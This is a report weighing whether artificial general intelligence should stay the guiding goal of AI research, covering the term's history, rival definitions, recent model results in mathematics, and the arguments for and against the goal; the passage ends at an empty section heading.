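# Should artificial general intelligence remain the guiding goal of AI research?

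## What AGI means and how it became a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks, which people and what counts as matching. For years the idea was confined to a small group of researchers outside the mainstream of their field. Some of the largest technology companies now pursue it openly. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

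The dispute is over whether a single distant aim like AGI should organise AI research at all. Such an aim is a north-star goal, meaning that a whole field uses it to choose and justify its work. A laboratory with AGI as its north star would choose whichever project seems to bring broad machine ability closer. A laboratory without it might start from a list of wants, such as better weather forecasts or earlier cancer diagnosis, and build whatever serves them. Critics say the AGI goal is vague, technically misconceived or dangerous, or that it lets the field avoid deciding what the technology is for. Defenders answer that it has focused researchers and produced the field's largest advances.

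The AI systems in this debate are mostly language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a passage by training on enormous quantities of text. In the process, they pick up the ability to answer questions, write and program. An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to take many steps towards an aim without a person directing each one. Researchers compare models and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

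Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. People often confuse it with AGI, but generality, the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, is different from how well the system does any one of them. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Early AGI researchers did, however, expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

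### From Dartmouth to the OpenAI Charter

The goal is decades older than the term AGI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought they might make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. Fifteen years later, Minsky was still predicting that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to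 Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

They did not, and much of the field turned to narrower problems on which it could show results. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess, came to symbolize that turn. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he took his doctorate in mathematics instead because the narrow work was so far from what he privately called "real AI". He told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

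The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for deterrence to hold. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take a person's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. Almost nobody noticed the term at the time.

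Goertzel and others coined the term again around 2002. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew that title would cause trouble, since narrow AI is real too. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends to ask for a better one, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it. He later criticized each of the three words, and conceded that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. The group learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years afterwards. The finished book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), distinguished the field from ordinary AI research as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term".

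A community grew up around the name. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and yearly conferences followed from 2008. At the workshop Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had been hiding their ambition to build AGI because they feared for their reputations. He told Muehlhauser that one of his main motives had been to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He also kept the conferences neutral about method, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to a particular approach. This neutrality let logicians, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers gather around a shared goal, but it also meant that the goal gave them no guidance about what to build, which critics have objected to ever since.

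People who worked in AI at the time disagree about how the new name affected the rest of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that those who used it wanted to return to AI's original goal. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School remembers the term as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, some of which, such as game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

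Legg took the ambition into industry in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company four years later. OpenAI, founded in 2015, wrote the term into its Charter in April 2018. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying that promise requires a view of what AGI is. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the new Charter by calling the company "all-in on AGI". By April 2026, however, OpenAI's newly published principles gave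 AGI less prominence, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Three families of definition

Most definitions of AGI fall into three groups, based on a system's behaviour, its inner workings or its effect on the world.

Google DeepMind defines AGI by behaviour, as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This has a large practical advantage, because an outsider can test behaviour without first explaining how the system produces it. But the wording doesn't specify which humans. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), which quotes this definition alongside those of DeepMind's rivals, notes that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) chooses the well-educated individual, and deliberately leaves out physical abilities such as motor skill.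 Many other definitions leave them out too. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car, but Mitchell says definitions dropped physical tasks once it became plain that machines would go on struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Other researchers think behaviour is the wrong place to look. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, separate human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. They care about the latter. Their definition lists five features of a system's architecture:

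- senses joined in a single embodied picture of the world;
- core directives that give the system its motivation;
- knowledge structures that it can form and revise without retraining;
- many closely connected specialist parts;
- a layer that coordinates them.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu's best argument is that a test score mixes ability with exposure to the material. A system may fail because it cannot reason or because it never met the material, and it may succeed because the answers were in its training data. One cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone. They add that a definition based on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. But definitions based on internal mechanisms are hard to verify. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions that rest on one mechanism, such as a world model or a self-improving learner, because these mechanisms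 are often impossible to compute or verify, or too abstract for any evidence to count against them. Subasioglu and Subasioglu avoid some of this problem by offering criteria that a system could fail, but they leave open whether a system that met them all would be truly intelligent.

OpenAI's Charter is the standard example of a definition by effect on the world. It measures AI against economically valuable work, so the standard moves whenever the kinds of work that are valuable change. It can also be classed as a definition by behaviour, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu do, because outperforming people is something a system does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the wording also leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. OpenAI has not used the definition consistently. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it describes AGI as "AI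 systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

A hypothetical system shows how much the families differ. Suppose a laboratory builds a program that handles any written, mathematical or planning task about as well as an educated adult. The program consists of four thousand separate models and a router that picks one for each request. The models share no knowledge, and the program loses whatever it worked out when a session ends. It starts work only when a person sets it a task, and it checks in after every step.

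This program is AGI by Google DeepMind's wording, at least if it is compared with ordinary educated people. It fails Subasioglu and Subasioglu's criteria badly, since it has no integrated senses and no body of knowledge that it can revise. It also fails OpenAI's Charter, because it is not highly autonomous and only matches an educated adult at tax law, which is far short of outperforming a tax lawyer. Suppose the laboratory instead trained a fleet of autonomous programs, each better than the professionals in one well-paid occupation, until the fleet covered the jobs that account for most of the wages paid. The fleet would satisfy the Charter, if it counts as one system, but it may be unable to learn a newly invented card game that nobody is paid to play.

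Definitions of AGI also differ on whether anyone must actually employ the system. In a 2023 review of nine definitions, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that the potential to replace labour is enough, because law or ethics might keep a fully capable system out of use.

The definitions also disagree about real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five groups of definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the performance-based definitions. The result under the economic definitions was inconclusive because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so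 the exercise illustrates the disagreement but does not measure its extent. The disagreement is a serious problem for a guiding goal because researchers would pursue broader test scores, a new architecture or the automation of paid work depending on which definition they used.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Current systems are strongest where a task has clear rules and an answer that someone can check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Wu Jiangfeng (吴绛枫, 2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), it can work alone for days on a single project that combines programming, historical research and design. In games it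 had never seen, with no instructions, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A month before the release, OpenAI had announced that an internal version had solved ten open mathematical problems, with proofs that a computer can check. But Astra is less reliable on longer tasks. Working alone, it can complete tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate, but tasks of about 12 hours with only a 50% success rate. It also does not carry what it works out in one task over to the next.

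### Four questions that people confuse

People arguing about AGI easily shift between whether it is possible, whether it has arrived, whether it is desirable and whether it is a good goal for research. This report is about only the last question, but the others are relevant to it.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could be good at everything, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could cover the range of things people can do, which is all that most definitions require. Goertzel had already granted that generality comes in degrees.

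Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. After the release of Astra, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test.

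Whether AGI is desirable depends on its consequences. Gubrud thought AGI was possible within decades and feared it. OpenAI's founders also thought it was possible, but they set out to build it for everyone's benefit.

None of these answers settles whether AGI is a good research goal. A doctor may want a cure for every cancer and still think a research council should fund work on particular tumours. Someone who doubts that machines will ever match people in every area may still defend the attempt for what researchers discover along the way. But the answers do change what a defender of the goal has to show. If AGI is impossible, only the by-products of pursuing it can justify the goal. If AGI is already here, the goal can no longer guide research. And if AGI would be a disaster, the case for dropping the goal grows stronger the more effectively it concentrates talent and money.

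## The case for keeping AGI as the goal

People who defend AGI as a goal make four claims: a large aim unites a field, building for generality has worked, general intelligence would serve most other purposes, and the public can prepare better for something that has a name. These claims are not equally strong, and the last is more a reason to keep the term "AGI" than to keep AGI as the goal.

### A large aim against small applications

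Nils Nilsson, who worked on AI from the early 1960s, spent much of his later career urging his colleagues to remember the field's original aim of general, humanlike problem solving. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had drifted from this aim towards "performance programs", each competent in one small area. In his later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) explains that he wanted more effort to go into what he called "habile" systems, alongside work on these programs. Habile systems would learn to use the specialised programs as tools, as people do.

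Nils Nilsson followed his 1995 article with "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), which proposed an "employment test" for the goal. The test measures progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably, from unskilled labour to management. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out that Nilsson then relaxed the test, so that a program needs only the potential to automate the jobs.

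A laboratory could try to pass the employment test with thousands of separate programs, one for each job. Nilsson argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems", which would start with modest built-in abilities and learn whatever job someone taught them. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) took up his proposal and illustrated the drawback of separate programs with IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy. To move Watson to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score new data. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person every time they faced a new kind of task.

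Researchers also need to be able to state their goal openly, because a goal that nobody can put in a grant application does little to organise anyone's work. Musser writes that in the 1990s, during one of AI's "winters", when money and confidence were short, Goertzel and others thought the field needed big ambitions again. Goertzel discovered only at his 2006 workshop how many researchers had been hiding the same ambition.

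The AI researcher Frederick Hayes-Roth (1997), by contrast, held in *Artificial Intelligence* that a field ought to be able to demonstrate incremental progress, which he acknowledged was a value judgement. A distant aim makes that hard, because nobody can tell whether a year's work has brought general intelligence closer. Nilsson's own history includes an example of a narrow target where everyone could see how far each team had got. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could most quickly cross 142 miles of desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best got less than seven and a half miles. DARPA announced another race three months later, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished it.

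Nilsson replied that a large aim can be approached in stages. He quoted Marvin Minsky's advice from 1961 to give a learning system a graded sequence of problems, each solvable with the methods developed for the one before. He also liked a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which ran from the object recognition of a two-year-old, through the language of a four-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, to the social understanding of an eight-year-old. This answers Hayes-Roth in principle, since each stage would be visible progress. But actual progress did not follow these stages, as language models reached research mathematics without acquiring a six-year-old's dexterity.

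The AGI community's own record also casts doubt on the claim that the aim prevents scattering, because its researchers scattered across designs instead of applications. Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers who all wanted AGI, thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. They admitted that their road map had started with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target, and that there were nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers.

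Nilsson was right about the kind of system that would come, but he expected it too soon. In 1995 he thought the return to general programs was beginning, and in 2010 he was still writing that the field had produced smart tools but no human-level AI. Today's agents, in which a general language model calls on specialised software, look a lot like his habile systems. It is harder to say whether anyone built them because they shared his goal of human-level AI.

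### What generality has produced

"The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument based on the field's history. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then methods with much less built-in knowledge overtook them by using more computation to search through possibilities or learn from data. Sutton concluded that researchers should put their effort into methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper.

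Sutton's essay supports general methods, but a general method can produce a very narrow machine. Deep Blue, one of his examples of success, could only play chess. The essay supports preferring search and learning over hand-built knowledge much more than it supports aiming at one system that does everything. Some critics think the No Free Lunch theorem rules out such a system.

Defenders of the AGI goal need cases where one general system did work that had seemed to require specialists. The largest came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, that each result took about three hours of computing on average, and that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made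 progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent come with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a program might find by searching through cases.

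In one paper, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the result implies that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. A computer has checked the 199-page proof. However, the result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours of computing.

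### How general was the model?

A model can be general in how people use it or in how its developers trained it. The October release is good evidence of general use, because a single prompt leaves little room to tailor a system to a problem and the solutions covered most areas of mathematics. It is much weaker evidence of general training, because a model trained only on proofs could also answer from one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls the system an "internal frontier model", which describes its rank but not its training.

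OpenAI has been more explicit about earlier models. In 2025 one of them reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Noam Brown, one of the three people on the team, wrote in a thread quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that "this isn’t an IMO-specific model". He contrasted it with Go and poker programs, which researchers had spent years developing to master a single domain. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* noted that OpenAI had been criticised for disclosing so little about the model.

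A later model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as "a new general-purpose reasoning model". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, tailored it to search through proof strategies or aimed it at this problem.

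GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case, because people outside OpenAI can use it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding its ten solutions, which were announced before the release, at about $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The released version also writes software, operates a computer and plays unfamiliar games, none of which a purpose-built theorem prover could do. But Astra scores much higher in advanced mathematics than in office work, so its generality is uneven, and it tends to do better on problems whose answers someone can check.

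The October model is therefore probably general in design, with extensive practice in formal reasoning. That is enough to show that a broad system can do specialists' work, but not that the same ability extends to medicine or law. When OpenAI presented an earlier model, it argued that mathematical skill reflects "broad, transferable reasoning skills", but a release that contains only mathematics cannot test this.

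### Did the AGI goal cause these results?

Even if the model was entirely general, the goal of AGI may not have produced it. Developers first train a language model to reduce its prediction loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next word. They then set it problems and reinforce the attempts that lead to correct answers. They can measure progress at either stage without mentioning AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world, and that once a model masters language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. If he is right, generality was a by-product of a target that a company could have pursued for other reasons, such as improving translation or search.

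OpenAI's account of its best-known proof also points to more immediate motives. In September 2026 the model that later produced the 722 manuscripts solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, had been resolved. Inspired by the rumours and by a jump in its own model's performance, it set the model to work on all the open problems in the set. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Rivalry and the wish to test a new model are enough to explain why OpenAI made the attempt.

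Human work may also have contributed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. If it had, their drafts would deserve some of the credit, and the model's generality would deserve less.

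Defenders of the AGI goal can reply that somebody had to choose the nearer targets. A company that wanted better translation could have stopped when its translations were good enough. A company that wanted theorems could have built a theorem prover, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, which together with a geometry program reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI trained one model on almost everything and kept making it larger, which is easier to explain if it was pursuing general intelligence. This is plausible but untested. Nearly all the leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind, say they are pursuing AGI, so nobody knows what an equally rich laboratory without that goal would have built. The goal probably helps explain why investors and researchers committed so much to general models, but the details of training, which used much nearer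 targets, do more to explain why those models succeeded.

### A means to most other ends

Demis Hassabis long described DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's current version, in which AGI could speed up scientific discovery and help with some of humanity's most pressing problems. The reasoning is that almost every problem people care about is partly a shortage of good thinking, and that because no one can know which problems will matter most in twenty years, it is better to invest in an ability that would help with nearly all of them.

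OpenAI applies the same reasoning to individuals. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out three goals for the company: an automated AI researcher, faster scientific and economic progress, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Its first benefits were practical, such as light at night and pumps that saved people from hauling water, but the larger ones came from uses people found later. They use the comparison to argue that a general technology can be worth building before anyone has a list of its uses. People would still decide what to do with it, and Altman and Pachocki expect deciding "what is worth doing" to become a key long-term role for them.

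Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, rejected the goal of human-level AI long before OpenAI existed. According to Nilsson, they argued that the goal was in some ways too modest, because AI programs already outperformed people in many areas, and in other ways pointless, because "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would go on building models of the brain to understand it. His point about employers gives a reason to expect that people will pursue human-level AI, but it doesn't show that they should.

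One argument for keeping AGI as the goal is that some kinds of human cognition are very scarce. Only a handful of people may be able to work on a given open problem in mathematics, and they have other work. A model that can spend a few hours on each of 4,000 such problems adds to that scarce supply. There is also plenty of demand. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages. But these figures measure usage and give little indication of how many discoveries followed.

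A harder objection is based on DeepMind's history. Its most celebrated contribution to science so far is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A critic can say that if the aim is to help biology, DeepMind has already shown how, by choosing an important problem and building a system for it.

Defenders reply that AlphaFold depended on unusual luck. Biologists had spent decades collecting the structures of well over a hundred thousand proteins in a public database that a program could learn from. Few scientific problems come with such a collection, and each one that does needs its own specialised system. A general system could read the literature of any field and propose what to try next. This is a strong point about the limits of specialised systems, but the evidence that general systems can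 overcome them still comes mostly from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within hours. A proposed drug has to go through trials, which more thinking can shorten only so much.

The promise that everyone will benefit has a separate problem. The 722 manuscripts came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, and a group of mathematicians that advises the company has warned that private models could create "a two-tier system" in research. Altman and Pachocki write that they want broad access and do not want to automate everything, which they think would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Yet OpenAI's Charter still defines AGI as highly autonomous. An assistant that helps people with projects they have chosen is a different product and may not need that much autonomy. Much of the appeal of the "personal AGI" is that it would be widely available and under its user's control, but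 a system can be general without being either.

### A name for the destination

In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people and companies define it differently. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, objected to the move away from the term. A company can stop saying "AGI" and keep trying to build it, which would make it harder for the public to notice what was coming.

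OpenAI's later statements partly support this. Two months after the company published principles that played down AGI, Altman and Pachocki promised a personal AGI to every person on Earth. How much OpenAI emphasizes the term is evidently a poor guide to its plans.

The same document also shows the limits of watching for the term "AGI". Altman and Pachocki believe that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that AI research done by AI will soon determine the pace of progress. Governments might want to prepare for that more urgently than for anything else in the plan, but they could easily miss it if they searched company announcements for "AGI", because Altman and Pachocki call such a system an "automated AI researcher".

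The main problem with using the term "AGI" in preparation is that it cannot serve as a trigger for action. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when necessary. Its inspectors could not decide when to act based on whether AGI was near, because two laboratories could disagree about whether the same system qualified. Thresholds for particular abilities, such as doing AI research without help or giving useful instructions for making a weapon, would work better.

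Some defenders hope to define AGI better, but the argument from preparation does not strictly need a better definition. "Climate change" is a loose name for many different effects, yet governments have negotiated under it and set temperature limits in degrees. The loose term gets the subject onto the agenda, and officials can then write precise rules. The term "AGI" could work the same way if someone writes the rules.

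This is a good reason to keep the term in public debate, but it does not show that AGI should be the goal, because the term is also useful to people who do not want AGI built. Gubrud first used the term in a warning about an arms race. Tegmark's institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months.

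## The case that the AGI goal harms research

The most detailed case against AGI as a research goal is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), by sixteen researchers at universities, companies and institutes. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote it for AI researchers, who they think have a special duty to help everyone else distinguish hype from reality.

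Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues make a weaker claim about causes than their paper's title suggests. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that every problem in the paper's section on bad science "exists independently of AGI", and that vague talk of AGI makes those problems worse. In *Position*, the slides for their conference talk, the group wrote that pursuing AGI "catalyzes known issues". A field that dropped the goal would therefore still have these problems, so the case depends on how much AGI adds to them, which the group does not measure. They could have compared papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and counted how many define their terms or state a hypothesis. They also don't say what finding would change their minds, but this omission is common in position papers. Yang, Li and Liu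 (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, audited 191 position papers from two conferences, including this one, and found only one that stated what would undermine its position.

### Illusion of consensus

People who use the same word for a goal tend to assume they agree about the goal, so they never argue about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this happens whenever journalists, companies or researchers repeat claims about AGI without asking what the word means. They don't object to contested concepts in general. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms use incompatible mathematical definitions, but they know this and argue openly about the values behind each one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want disputes about AGI to be just as open, and to be treated as signs that people want different things.

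The AGI goal helps cause this problem, because the illusion of agreement depends on a shared word. But few people who study AGI seem to share the illusion. Fletcher and Khan conclude that research definitions narrow the term's possible meanings without removing the ambiguity, and they call AGI a "contested research space". Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe groups that pursue "incompatible visions under the same banner". Even Altman has complained that companies define the term differently.

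Politicians and investors are more exposed. In January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen and chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hendrix that she wondered what listeners thought Son was talking about. She also predicted that organisations would declare AGI achieved because so much money had already gone into it, and eighteen months later executives at OpenAI and NVIDIA declared it achieved.

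### Supercharging bad science

Vague concepts let researchers claim more than they have tested. In 2022 one team reported that its model could link particular objects to a wider visual context, and offered this as evidence of "imagination". The model may have been able to do this, but that would not amount to imagination in the human sense. The claim lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call construct validity "external validity", a term that more often refers to whether a result holds outside the test.

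They think AI researchers also blur two distinctions. Engineers want to know whether a system works, while scientists want to know whether it works for the reason they proposed. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, told Hendrix that when a new model works, people reason backwards to an explanation and treat the model's success as proof of whatever theory they favour. Researchers also present exploratory work, which looks for patterns, as confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis they already had. Someone who tries forty variations and reports the best one as though it had been the plan hasn't tested a hypothesis.

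If a laboratory sets out to improve "general reasoning" without specifying what that includes, no result can prove its researchers wrong. Suppose they average the scores from twelve existing tests, such as logic puzzles and school mathematics. The new model averages 71 and the old one 64, so they announce that general reasoning has improved. A critic then shows that the new model is worse at planning a week of deliveries. The researchers can reply that planning is a separate skill. If the average had fallen, they could have said that the tests were out of date.

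Now suppose another laboratory wants a program that warns hospital pharmacists about dangerous combinations of drugs. Its researchers announce in advance that they will test the program at three hospitals that supplied none of the training data. To pass, it must catch at least 95% of the combinations that two experienced pharmacists catch, with no more than one false alarm per twenty patients. The program catches 88%, so it fails. The researchers trace most of the misses to one hospital where the doctors use their own abbreviations.

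The pharmacy project can fail because its researchers said beforehand what would count as success, and researchers on a broad project could do the same. The reasoning laboratory could have promised that its model would beat the old one on at least nine of twelve new tests, chosen by outsiders after training ended. That claim about general reasoning could have turned out false. So the harm comes from vagueness, and the AGI goal contributes only to the extent that it encourages researchers to be vague.

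OpenAI's 2026 mathematical results weaken this part of the case, because a company that openly pursues AGI published hundreds of claims precise enough for others to refute. Its larger claim, that skill at mathematics carries over to other reasoning, is still too vague to test because OpenAI hasn't said which other skills it expects to improve, or by how much.

### Presuming value-neutrality

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a value-laden concept, meaning that it rests on a judgement about what is good or important. They reject the common view that it is a quantity like mass, which a scientist can measure without deciding whether it is good to have, because calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. Their example is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It scores an agent by the reward it would collect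 in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight. The formula includes no human purpose, but the weighting determines which successes matter. Success in an environment that takes a very long program to describe, such as a hospital ward or a town council, adds almost nothing to the score.

Narrower AI goals can also hide moral choices. A program that schedules surgery to minimise the average wait will favour quick cases over slow ones, and its developers may never notice that they have made a moral choice, but patients and surgeons will probably complain. The goal of "more intelligence" attracts less scrutiny because it sounds like a good thing. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) proposes that research programmes and funding agencies should have to explain why general intelligence is valuable and take seriously the possibility that it isn't.

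Some AGI advocates avoid this problem by stating their values openly. OpenAI's Charter makes economic value the standard, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise it for choosing the wrong value. Recent test results have little bearing on this debate about values, because a high score cannot show that the test rewarded something worth having.

### Goal lottery

Researchers sometimes adopt a goal because of luck or money rather than scientific or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues borrow this idea from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips that do many calculations in parallel happened to be available. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on data, had been neglected for decades while the industry bet heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists.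 As a present-day example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, because economic value is convenient for a company but a poor summary of what science or society needs. They also cite the habit of chasing top benchmark scores.

The history of deep learning doesn't clearly count against AGI. AGI researchers also had the bad luck to be out of favor in the 1990s, and they would have had more room to work if the field had followed the advice to support many goals. This history is a good argument for keeping unpopular research alive, but AGI no longer falls into that category.

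A profit motive also doesn't show that a goal lacks merit, since companies developed antibiotics for profit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues need separate evidence that AGI is a poor aim. That evidence has become harder to find since they wrote, because companies' general-purpose models have settled open problems in mathematics. Incentives still seem to influence what those models work on, since rumours of other people's solutions helped prompt OpenAI to work on the Millennium Prize Problems.

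### Generality debt

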